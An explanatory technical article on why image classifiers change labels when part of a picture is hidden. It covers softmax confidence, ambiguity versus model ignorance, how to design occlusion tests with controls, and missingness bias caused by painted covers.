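# Reading an image classifier's output when part of the picture is hidden: confusion or low confidence

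## What a changed label can mean

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to label pictures from a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier that labels a whole picture correctly may return an unrelated label when a hand, a lamp post or a patch of blank pixels covers part of it. Hiding part of an object or picture is called occlusion. The model can be both confused and unsure when it returns an unrelated label, though people who receive one usually want to know which it was.

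*Network Visualization Based on Occlusion Sensitivity*, a 2017 demonstration from the software company MathWorks, uses a photograph of its author playing the horn. ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, labelled the photograph "French horn". When the author painted a grey square of 71 by 71 pixels near the middle of the 224 by 224 picture, covering about a tenth of its area, the label changed to "notebook". When the square covered his head instead, the label stayed "French horn". He guessed that the network "thinks" the square looks like a notebook (the quotation marks are his).

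The printed output neither supports nor refutes that guess. The command he used, `classify`, returns only the name of the top class, so the output would be the same whether "notebook" narrowly beat "French horn" or took nearly all the probability. Later in the post he switches to `predict`, which returns a score for every class, and slides the square across more than 50,000 positions. But he follows only the score for "French horn" and never shows the one for "notebook". The "French horn" score fell most when the square hid the valves and valve slides, which identifies the part of the picture the original label depended on.

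### From raw scores to a label

For each class on its list the network computes a logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so the label is the class with the highest logit. The confidence is the largest probability, and the margin is the difference between the two largest logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A class that leads a rival by 2 logits is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as that rival, regardless of the other classes' logits.

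Suppose that "notebook" leads by 2 logits and that the other 999 classes are exactly level. Its probability is then 7.4 / (7.4 + 999), or 0.7%, but `classify` still prints it because it is the highest. With a lead of 10 logits, the probability is 22,026 / (22,026 + 999), or 95.7%. It reaches one half at a lead of about 6.9. With only ten classes, a lead of 2 gives 7.4 / (7.4 + 9), or 45%. Real logits are never this even, but the arithmetic shows that a label alone is compatible with almost any confidence, and that a confidence is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes.

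Unless the developers added an entry for "none of these", a classifier with a fixed list has to name one of its classes for every picture, including pictures of things that are not on the list. MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* gives the example of Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel, for which GoogLeNet, another standard network, has no class. For a photograph of her on grass, GoogLeNet gave "miniature poodle" a probability of 0.23, "toy poodle" 0.17 and "Tibetan terrier" 0.11, with the remaining half spread over the other classes. In *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), a picture of boxing, which is also missing from the usual list of 1,000 classes, was labelled "volleyball" with a probability of 0.38. The top five classes were all sports and had a combined probability of 0.78, so the answer was about as sensible as the list allowed.

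### What drives the new label

The first thing to find out about a changed label is its cause, and there are several candidates.

A changed label can reflect which part of the object remains visible. MathWorks slid a small grey cover over a photograph of the dog Laika and recorded how the score of each leading class changed. Her back counted strongly in favour of the two poodle classes, while her mouth and ears counted towards "Tibetan terrier". As those results would suggest, a second photograph that showed mostly her face was labelled "Tibetan terrier", with a score of 0.57. Covering her back in the first photograph might well have a similar effect. The label can also change because the network learned a broader pattern than the class name suggests. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) describes a classifier whose "sunglass"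 class had in effect become "human face wearing sunglasses". When the face was hidden, the classifier returned the wrong category, although the sunglasses were still visible.

The new label may name another object in the picture. Photographs of a desk often also show a monitor and a coffee mug, and all three are classes in ImageNet, the dataset that defines the 1,000 classes. If a cover hides the intended subject, the classifier may correctly name one of the other objects, but its answer still counts as an error because the dataset gives the picture only one label.

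The surroundings can matter as much as any one object. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, divided pictures into a coarse grid and read off the top class for each cell, then covered the labelled object and read the grid again. With every basketball hidden, a network called MaxViT still gave "basketball" in at least one background cell in 98% of the pictures of that class, and the figure was the same for "bearskin", the tall military hat. The players and courts seem to explain the basketball result, and the uniforms the bearskin one. An unchanged label after occlusion is therefore weak evidence that the model still responds to the object. The same caution applies to the square over the musician's head, which changed nothing.

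The covering object can also change the label. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) shows three photographs from the COCO dataset in which a cat is partly hidden, first by a suitcase, then by another cat, then by a boot. COCO's list of object classes includes suitcases but not boots. A classifier with that list could answer "suitcase" for the first picture and be right about the object in front. It has no correct label for the boot, so whatever the boot contributes to the scores must go to some other class.

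A painted patch can act as evidence for a class. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that a network had learned to treat an image border without structure as a sign of "aeroplane". A flat grey square could trigger a similar association. Karjauv found a stranger case in a picture of a garden spider on its web. ResNet-50 labelled the spider "garden spider" and the area around it "spider web". When Karjauv masked the spider, several neighbouring patches of web flipped to "garden spider". He then had an image generator remove the spider and fill in the web, and ResNet-50 correctly labelled those patches "spider web". When he applied the same mask to this new picture, they flipped to "garden spider" again. Masks of other colours had the same effect. This is one picture, and the mechanism is unexplained, but here the mask triggered the change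 and the web alone did not. Missingness bias is the general term for shifts caused by how the hidden region is represented rather than by the loss of what was there.

Finally, a model may favour certain classes when a picture gives it little information. *Cautious Deep Learning* tested the network Inception-v4 on 100 images of random noise. An even split over 1,000 classes would give each 0.001, but "kite" averaged 0.084 and "envelope" 0.031. In *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020), a network with ten classes labelled nearly all noise images "bird". The bias, a constant that the last layer adds to each class whatever the input, did not explain this, because "bird" did not have the highest constant and the part of the score that depends on the input was not small. An occluded photograph is far from pure noise, so these results show an extreme case, but such a preference should matter more as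 more of the picture is hidden.

### How strongly the scores favour it

The scores directly show how strong a label is, which is a separate matter from what caused it. A weak guess is a label that wins with low confidence, like "miniature poodle" at 0.23, while a confident error is a wrong label that wins with high confidence. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two ImageNet pictures that the network EfficientNet mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other as "stone wall" at 88%. Similarly, Inception-v4 put more than 0.5 on a single class, such as "ant" or "poncho", for seven of the eleven paintings in *Cautious Deep Learning*.

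No fixed value separates low confidence from high, partly because scores depend on the number of classes. With two classes, the top score is always at least 0.5. With 1,000 classes, an even split would give each class 0.001, so a top score of 0.23 is 230 times that. A model that reports 0.8 is right eight times in ten only if it is well calibrated, which can't be determined from a single output.

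As a technical term, confusion means that a model's scores favour a wrong class because the model responds to something in the picture as evidence for that class, whatever its confidence. The term does not imply that the network feels puzzled, and "confidence" likewise refers to a number, not a feeling of being sure. Under this definition, confusion and low confidence can easily occur together, as the two photographs of Laika help to show.

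| Picture | Label and confidence | What the scores respond to | Confusion? | Low confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laika on grass | "miniature poodle", 0.23 | her back, head and ears | yes | yes |
| Laika sitting | "Tibetan terrier", 0.57 | her nose and mouth | yes | no |
| Random noise | "kite", 0.08 on average | unknown | unknown | yes |
| Horn player with grey square | "notebook", no score printed | unknown | unknown | unknown |

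In the sitting photograph, "Tibetan terrier" has a probability of 0.57, more than all the other classes combined, so "no" seems fair, though 0.57 is far from certain. No label on the list would have been strictly right for either photograph. The row for the horn player shows what someone usually knows when they have only a label. Running `predict` on the covered picture would immediately fill in the row's last column. Filling the other two gaps would take more pictures, with the cover or the content changed, because the score for "notebook" would not show the cause, whether it was 0.9 or 0.1.

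### Ambiguity and model ignorance

Uncertainty about a covered picture can come from the picture or from the model. It comes from the picture when the visible part fits several classes. This is ambiguity, which the technical literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a handwritten two-digit number with part missing. What remains could be 41 or 11, and if the damage is bad enough, the best possible answer is a probability of one half for each. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point that two classes that separate cleanly on two measurements may overlap when one measurement is removed. Occlusion removes measurements in this way. More training would not help with the damaged number, but uncovering the digit would.

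Model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, arises when the model has not learned how to handle this kind of input. If a flat grey square hides a horn's valves but leaves the bell and the player's hands in view, a person would still call it a horn. A network trained without such squares may have no reliable way to classify the picture, even though the visible evidence is good enough. Mucsányi and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car that was trained mostly on daylight video and then has to drive at night.

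A single probability cannot show whether a model is uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and treats every possible bias as equally likely, averages over all of them and also arrives at one half. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar problem with facial expressions. A score meant to capture ambiguity had a rank correlation of 0.657 with disagreement between human annotators, but the score meant to capture model ignorance also correlated with that disagreement, at 0.586. The paper concludes that no single number can separate ambiguous faces from inputs unlike the training data.

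Having many people label each picture can help distinguish ambiguous pictures from ones the model has learned badly. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) uses small photographs, each labelled independently by at least 50 people. The pictures its model marked as most ambiguous were mainly poor or unclear ones that people disagreed about, while those where it attributed its uncertainty mostly to model ignorance were unusual pictures that it had learned badly. The match was imperfect. For example, annotators disagreed about a picture of a cat in someone's arms, although it does not look especially ambiguous.

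*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the two terms in different ways, and *Position* (2025) finds that published definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that it can't be defined, as it commonly is, as whatever uncertainty more data would remove. The proof uses a case in which every training example comes from one region, the question concerns another, and a hidden fact determines the labels only in that other region. More examples from the first region don't reduce the uncertainty, however many there are, but one labelled example from the second removes it. Something similar may happen with covered pictures. If a network has trained only on unobstructed horns, another million pictures of them might help it less with covered horns than a few hundred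 pictures of partly covered ones.

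## Setting up an occlusion test

Finding out why "French horn" became "notebook" requires a series of copies of the picture, each with a different part covered. The standard procedure comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). To test whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at every position.

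### Sliding a cover across the picture

The test starts with photographs that the model labels correctly, because the cover can't have caused an error that was already there. The tester also records the margin on each uncovered photograph, since a label that led by a tenth of a logit may flip when almost anything changes.

The next settings are the size of the cover and the step by which it moves. MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity*, a ready-made function for this test, defaults to a cover with 20% of the picture's width and height and a step of 10%. On a 224-by-224-pixel picture, that is a 45-pixel square, about 4% of the area, moving 22 pixels at a time. A smaller step gives a finer map but takes longer, and a smaller cover picks out smaller details but, as MathWorks warns, can give noisier results.

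Two other defaults affect how the map looks. The function lets the cover hang over the edge of the picture, so covers at the border hide less than those in the middle. Switching this off makes every cover hide the same area. The function also smooths the results to the full size of the picture, so about a hundred measurements can look like one for every pixel.

The last choice is the fill, which replaces the hidden pixels. Zeiler and Fergus used plain grey, and the MathWorks function uses the picture's average colour. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant from 2014 that used random pixel values. No fill is automatically neutral, so a test needs at least two different fills.

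The cover then moves from left to right and top to bottom. At each position, the network labels the picture again in a run called a forward pass.

### What to record

Zeiler and Fergus drew two maps for each photograph. For each position of the square, one map showed the probability of the correct class and the other showed the most probable label. Their best-known example is a photograph of a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a ball. For most positions the label stayed "Pomeranian". When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

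The probability map shows where the evidence for "Pomeranian" is, but not which class replaced "Pomeranian" as the top label. The score of "notebook" was unknown because of the same gap. The label map shows the top class without its score, so it misses any change that leaves the top class the same, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.40 when no other class scores above 0.30.

The label was much less stable in another of their photographs, which shows an Afghan hound among other objects. The figure's legend, on a page from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, lists ten winning labels. Some are other dogs, such as "Irish setter", while "mortarboard" and "academic gown" may name things that people in the picture were wearing. "Ice lolly" is harder to explain, and *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) singles it out as a sign that the case needs further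 investigation. A map of the correct class alone would not have shown this label.

Storing all the logits makes it possible to draw both maps later and to tell apart changes that produce the same probability. Suppose that "Pomeranian" has a logit of 12, "tennis ball" has 8 and every other class is far below. "Pomeranian" then has a probability of 98%. That probability falls to 50% if the cover removes evidence for the dog and lowers the "Pomeranian" logit to 8, but also if the cover adds evidence for the ball and raises the "tennis ball" logit to 12. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so it is safest to subtract each picture's average logit before comparing pictures.

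Covering part of an image can also raise a class's score by hiding evidence for other classes. The score for "miniature poodle" went up when MathWorks hid the mouth or legs of a dog named Laika.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that their network did locate objects, since hiding the object lowered the probability of the correct class. That conclusion is fair for the three photographs they show, but it need not hold for other pictures or networks, as Karjauv's basketball courts show. The test should measure the classifier's final output, because an inner layer can respond to a different part of the picture. For example, in Zeiler and Fergus's car photograph, the strongest pattern in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, yet the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel.

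### Hiding scattered or ranked regions

A single sliding cover can miss evidence that appears in two places. If either the bell or the valves is enough for the classifier to output "French horn", hiding one at a time may change the output very little, and both will look unimportant on the map. Hiding many regions at once avoids this problem but no longer shows which region was responsible.

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and set a random selection of them to black. Hiding 100 of the 196 patches removes 51% of the picture. They averaged five runs because the result depends on which patches are hidden. This test measures how well a model classifies pictures with random parts missing, and it is better suited to comparing models than to explaining a single label.

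An ordered test ranks the patches by importance and hides the most important first. Naseer and colleagues took their ranking from the attention of a separate network, DINO, which is good at picking out the main object. They point out that half of the foreground information may be in only 10% of the pixels, so "50% hidden" can mean very different things in a random test and an ordered one. The robustness tests in *CODI* (2026) hide the patches with the most attention to check whether recognition still works without the most representative parts, and also hide random patches to check for losses unrelated to the content.

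A ranking of patches by importance can be wrong. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by how closely the network's description of it matched its description of the whole picture. When they hid the highest-scoring patches from a standard vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, its accuracy on ImageNet did not fall, even with more than half of the patches hidden, and it rose by as much as 1.2%. Hiding the lowest-scoring patches cut accuracy by up to 60% when 70% of the patches were hidden. Most of the high-scoring patches were background. An ordered test should therefore be run twice, once hiding the highest-ranked patches first and once hiding the lowest-ranked first. If hiding the highest-ranked patches does less harm, the ranking doesn't measure what the label depends on.

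The choice of test can also affect which model looks better. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) tested networks that had gained layers during training by masking pictures at random and by semantic content. Among networks trained to reconstruct missing parts of pictures, the best of those that had gained layers classified more robustly under both kinds of masking. For the DINOv3 family, they claim the benefit only for semantic masking.

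### Painted covers and real objects

Painted covers are easy to add, and the tester knows exactly which pixels they hide, but real obstructions have texture, cast shadows and belong to the scene. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* tested how well painted covers can stand in for real obstructions. The study used video crops of objects from 23 classes, sorted by how much of the object was hidden by something real: none, up to half, or more than half. For comparison, it added white, black, noise and zebra-print boxes, as well as cut-out objects, to the crops with nothing hidden. It then ranked 14 models on each kind of occlusion.

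The rankings were similar, and those for solid boxes and cut-out objects came closest to the ranking for real occlusion. A standard statistic for agreement between rankings, which has a maximum of 78 for six kinds of occlusion and 14 models, was 71.0 at the milder level and 65.5 at the more severe one. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* concludes that any of the covers is suitable for studying the effect of occlusion on accuracy. This goes further than the evidence, because two covers can put the 14 models in the same order while one lowers their accuracy far more than the other. Similar rankings also don't imply that a black box and a real suitcase would produce the same wrong label.

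The type of cover affects how much accuracy a model loses. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) hid parts of cars with either flat grey or cut-outs of foliage, smoke and rubble, and found that foliage and rubble reduced accuracy more than grey did.

If a real lamp post changed the label, the best comparison is another photograph taken from the same position without the post. If that isn't possible, painting a solid lamp post shape in a flat colour onto a clear photograph of the same kind of object at least keeps the shape and area of the hidden part about right.

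### How accuracy falls as more is hidden

Running the test at several occlusion sizes gives a curve of accuracy against the fraction hidden. Naseer and colleagues blacked out half of each ImageNet picture at random. ResNet50, a convolutional network, got 0.1% of the pictures right, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, still got 70% right.

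More recent measurements make the contrast look less general. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label a picture by matching it to written class names. They used 18 classes of vehicle and hid 0% to 100% of each picture in steps of 5%, always with the same grey. The grey formed either large connected areas, such as a curtain moving in from the left or six vertical bars, or fine scattered marks resembling rain and snow. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) reports a similar sweep with one black rectangle, but for estimating which way an object faces, so its results are only a rough guide to the effect on classification.

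| Study | Model and task | Cover | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues | ResNet50, 1,000 classes | random black patches, 50% of picture | 0.1% |
| Naseer and colleagues | DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | random black patches, 50% of picture | 70% |
| Naseer and colleagues | DeiT-B, 1,000 classes | random black patches, 90% of picture | 37% |
| *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* | ResNet-50, 23 classes | real objects: none, up to half, over half of object | 76.1%, 69.6%, 58.7% |
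| *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* | Swin-B, 23 classes | real objects: none, up to half, over half of object | 91.8%, 82.6%, 74.4% |
| van Woerden and colleagues | PE-Core-ViT-L/14, 18 classes | grey bars: none, about 80% of picture | 81.0%, about 59% |
| van Woerden and colleagues | PE-Core-ViT-L/14, 18 classes | grey "rain": none, about 80% of picture | 81.0%, about 21% |
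| *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* | direction within 30 degrees | black rectangle: 0%, 40%, 70%, 80% of object's box | 79.8%, 74.8%, 44.0%, 20.4% |

The two ResNet-50 results are far apart. With most of the object hidden, 58.7% is still well above the 4% or so expected from guessing among 23 classes. The tests differ in several ways. The second network had extra training on clear pictures of its 23 classes, and the pictures at each level show different scenes, not one scene with more and more covered. Even so, it would be a mistake to quote the 0.1% as the general effect of hiding half a picture from a ResNet. Scattered black squares also add hundreds of sharp edges, which may account for part of the damage.

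The vehicle results support that reading, since only the arrangement differed, not the colour or total area. The arrangement also affected how the network designs compared. A convolutional CLIP network and a transformer version both started at 34.8% accuracy. They remained about equally accurate with the moving curtain, but the transformer kept much more of its accuracy under snow. The test set had only about 30 pictures per class and each test ran once, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap between bars and rain is nearly 39 points.

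Occlusion percentages from different studies rarely measure the same thing. Naseer and colleagues and van Woerden and colleagues give the share of the whole picture that is hidden, while the rectangle sweep uses the share of a box drawn round the object. Covering 30% of a picture could hide all of a small bird or a third of a bus, so a test should record how much of the object and how much of the picture is hidden.

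To compare whole curves, van Woerden and colleagues reduce each one to a single number. With accuracies $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_{20}$ at 0%, 5% and so on up to 100% hidden, the normalised area under the curve is

$$\text{NAUC} = \frac{1}{A_0}\cdot\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=0}^{19}\frac{A_i + A_{i+1}}{2}$$

The score is the average accuracy over all occlusion levels, divided by the accuracy on uncovered pictures. To score 100%, a model would have to be as accurate on a blank grey rectangle as on a clear photograph, so the practical maximum is well below that.

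Dividing by $A_0$ can mislead. When van Woerden and colleagues trained a new final layer on one network, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its NAUC under snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. They describe this as a loss of robustness. Multiplying each NAUC by the matching accuracy on clear pictures gives an average accuracy under snow of 30.0% before retraining and 31.7% after. The retrained network was therefore no worse in absolute terms, and its NAUC fell because its accuracy on clear pictures had risen.

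A flat curve can mislead for a similar reason. *PoseBench* (2026), a test of how well networks match objects by pose, grouped its pictures by how much of the object's surface was visible. The score of a network called DeiT III hardly fell as less of the surface was visible, but it was only 0.53 to 0.57 throughout. The paper calls this a floor effect, because a model that does badly on fully visible objects has little room to get worse.

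### Controls

A control is an extra picture that rules out another explanation for a change in the label. Four controls cover most of what can go wrong in an occlusion test.

Repeating the test with a second fill separates the effect of losing the hidden content from the effect of the fill itself. The second cover must have the same outline and position as the first. If "notebook" is the top label under both grey and noise, the grey colour probably didn't cause that result. If it is the top label only under grey, the fill may be the cause.

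Covering an area of the same size in the background controls for the effect of having a cover that size anywhere in the picture. If a square over the wall behind the musician also produces "notebook", the label does not depend on the valves being hidden. The covered background has to be free of other evidence for the class, so a basketball court would be a poor choice for a picture of a basketball.

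Placing the cover on a picture with no object, such as a bare wall or a lawn, shows whether the cover itself raises the logit for a particular class. The classifier labels the uncovered picture too, so the test should compare the logits with and without the cover. The cover must be a fixed colour. Software that fills it with each picture's average colour will spoil this control, because the square almost disappears on a plain wall.

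Finally, uncovered images should go through the same program as the covered ones. They provide the baseline for every comparison and reveal errors in resizing or colour conversion that would otherwise look like effects of occlusion. A cover of zero size should leave every logit unchanged.

A picture with both the Pomeranian's face and the ball hidden would also be useful. If "tennis ball" were no longer the top label, the visible ball would be the likely reason it ranked first in the earlier picture.

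### A worked plan

Suppose we test a network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, using 100 photographs that it labels correctly. A cover of 48 by 48 pixels hides 4.6% of each picture. Moving the cover in steps of 16 pixels gives (224 − 48) / 16 + 1 = 12 positions across and 12 down, or 144 in all, with the last one ending exactly at the edge. The test uses two fills for the cover, a fixed grey and random noise.

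For the random test, the tester divides the picture into a grid of 196 patches and hides 10% to 90% of them in steps of 10 percentage points, with five random draws at each level. For the ordered test, the tester uses the same nine levels but ranks the patches by how far the original class's probability fell when the sliding cover lay over them. The tester runs this test twice, hiding the patches with the largest falls first in one run and those with the smallest first in the other. The set also includes ten photographs of empty scenes.

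| Part of the test | Passes per picture | Pictures | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photographs | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Sliding cover: 144 positions, 2 fills | 288 | 100 | 28,800 |
| Random patches: 9 levels, 5 draws, 2 fills | 90 | 100 | 9,000 |
| Ordered patches: 9 levels, 2 directions, 2 fills | 36 | 100 | 3,600 |
| Empty scenes: unchanged, then sliding cover with 2 fills | 289 | 10 | 2,890 |
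| Total | | | 44,390 |

Unless the object fills the frame, some positions of the sliding cover miss it, so the background control needs no extra passes. With 1,000 classes and four bytes per logit, the stored results take up about 180 megabytes. Most of the compute depends on the step size. Moving the cover one pixel at a time would give 177 × 177 = 31,329 positions for each photograph and fill, more than the whole sliding test in this plan.

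Someone investigating a single puzzling label can start by running the classifier on six images: the uncovered photograph, the covered photograph whose label changed, the same photograph with a different fill for the cover, the same photograph with the cover moved to the background, an empty scene, and that empty scene with the cover added.

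## Checking whether the cover is read as an object

If changing the fill suggests that the grey square caused the horn player's "notebook" label, that is a case of missingness bias. The square need not look like a notebook to cause it. A cover's colour, outline or sharp edge can each raise the score of a wrong class, as can the pattern that several small covers form.

### Black patches and crossword puzzles

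Jain, Salman and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They divided each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and hid increasing numbers of them from two networks of similar size. They painted the hidden patches black for ResNet-50 and used token dropping for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position, and can process any number of tokens. Token dropping deletes the hidden patches' tokens before the network combines them, so only the visible patches enter the calculation. This doesn't work for ResNet-50 because it is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a continuous picture and needs a value for every pixel.

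In one example, both networks correctly labelled a photograph of a flatworm. When some of the patches were blackened, ResNet-50 returned "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. It returned "crossword puzzle" when the patches were chosen at random, and scattered black squares do look rather like a crossword grid. When the tokens were dropped instead, ViT-S either kept "flatworm" or changed to "sea slug".

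The same thing happened across the whole set. With half the patches blackened at random, ResNet-50's labels were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the pictures, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ViT-S's labels stayed spread almost evenly over the classes.

Jain and colleagues also counted how many pictures changed label as they hid patches, first in random order and then in order of saliency, an estimate of how much each part of the picture affects a network's output. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black, and its labels changed quickly even when they hid the least salient patches, mostly background, first. For ViT-S, they dropped the same patches from the input, and it kept most of its labels. They conclude that the black paint did more damage than the loss of content. The two networks also differ in design, though, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate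 the effect of the paint. In an appendix, they tested ViT-S with blackened patches. It did much better than ResNet-50 but worse than when the patches were dropped, so both the design and the black paint seem to matter.

Their third measure compares the old and new labels using WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. In it, "sea slug" is much closer to "flatworm" than "crossword puzzle" is. Once a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the old ones, while those from ViT-S were still related. The same comparison gives a quick first check for a single label. Lost detail is a plausible cause if a covered French horn becomes "trombone", but a change to "crossword puzzle" is a reason to check whether the cover was read as an object.

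Jain and colleagues also filled the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel, and the results were close to those for black. A wrong label that stays the same under a second fill may therefore still come from the cover, since both fills share its outline and arrangement. Hiding the same area with a different shape would test whether the outline or arrangement matters. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but blur also hides less, since people could still roughly make out what was in a completely blurred picture. Very large patches also reduced the bias, which suggests that a single big square, like the one on the horn player, is less risky than many small, scattered ones.

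The bias also affects maps of which regions matter. LIME, a common way to make them, hides many random sets of regions and estimates how much each region contributes to a class's score. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the most important regions under one colour matched those under another barely more than expected by chance. A map made with a sliding cover relies on the same kind of comparison, so it could also change with the fill.

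### Measuring the drift

Jain and colleagues summarise the drift towards a few classes with class entropy. If $q'_k$ is the share of covered pictures that receive label $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k q'_k \ln q'_k$$

Class entropy is zero when every picture gets the same label and highest when the labels are evenly spread. It depends only on the labels, not on how confident the model was in them. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes labels 1,000 covered photographs, one from each class. If it labels them all "maze" with a confidence of 0.02, the class entropy is 0. If it labels them all correctly with the same confidence, the class entropy is 6.9, the maximum.

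The changes to "crossword puzzle" could therefore be confident errors, weak guesses or a mixture. Jain and colleagues do not report the confidence of the changed labels, even in the appendix. If most were weak guesses, a slight preference for a few classes would be enough to decide the label. High scores would not be conclusive either, because Decker, Tresp and Buettner find in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for inputs altered the way explanation methods alter them.

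Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a formula that compares the labels with and without covers. With $q_k$ as the share of uncovered pictures that receive label $k$, the missingness bias is

$$B = \sum_k q'_k \ln \frac{q'_k}{q_k}$$

This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of frequencies is from another. It is zero when the frequencies match. It is in nats here because the logarithms are natural.

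Suppose a classifier gives four labels equally often on uncovered pictures, 25% each, and covers change the shares to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The first label contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.25) = 0.72. Each of the others contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.25) = −0.09, or −0.27 for the three. The total is 0.45 nats. If every covered picture received the same label, the total would be ln 4, or 1.39. When the uncovered labels are evenly spread over $K$ classes, as in this example, $B$ equals $\ln K - H$, so the formula and class entropy provide the same information.

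$B$ can be zero even when every label is wrong. This would happen if covers turned every "cat" into "dog" and every "dog" into "cat", and the two were equally common. The formula can also count a reasonable change as bias. Covering random parts of brain scans will hide some tumours completely, so "healthy" should become more common. Comparing two fills over the same regions avoids this problem.

$B$ is also hard to use in small tests, because if a label appears only on covered pictures, its $q_k$ is zero and $B$ is infinite. With 100 photographs and 1,000 classes, this will happen very often. Counting how often the suspicious label appears is simpler. If the same grey square changes the label of 30 out of 100 unrelated photographs to "notebook", the square is almost certainly responsible. If it does so only for the photograph of the horn player, something about that photograph must matter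 as well.

### The colour and outline of a cover

A label can be closely related to the correct one and still come from the cover. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that when they painted the bird in an image black, ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse "black grouse" and a bee-eater "kite" (the bird of prey) or "vulture". "Black grouse" would count as very close to the original label in WordNet, even though the paint seems to have caused the change.

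The outline of a cover can also reveal what is behind it. A black cover that follows the exact outline of a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi first hid objects with covers that matched their outlines. They then cut each cover into quarters and swapped the quarters between opposite corners of the picture. This kept the colour and total area the same, but removed the outline and exposed parts of the object.

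Accuracy should rise sharply when part of a hidden object is uncovered. For classes such as "sunglasses" and "obelisk", it rose much less with black or grey covers than with a method designed to keep the cover out of the calculation. The classifier could probably already identify these objects from their intact outlines. The cover's colour may also have helped, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.

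Someone who hid the sunglasses and still got "sunglasses" might wrongly conclude that the model relies on the face. A rectangular cover avoids this problem, but it may also hide the nose and ears, and Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a rectangle could itself resemble a class such as "crate".

### Leaving the hidden part out of the calculation

Token dropping removes the colour and texture of the cover altogether. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use it to find out which patches a label depends on. They remove one token at a time from a picture with 196 tokens and record the change in the probability of the correct class:

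$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the probability with all the tokens, and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is the probability without token $k$. A large positive value means the patch supported the label. If the patches with the largest values lie outside the object, the label depends heavily on the surroundings.

Kang and colleagues also show eight pictures that ResNet-50 mislabelled after masking, but that vision transformers labelled correctly with the same patches dropped. ResNet-50 labelled a panda "soccer ball", a corgi "doormat" and a brambling (a small bird) "crossword puzzle". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. The cause of each error is also unclear, since a panda with parts missing might resemble a black and white soccer ball whatever fills the gaps.

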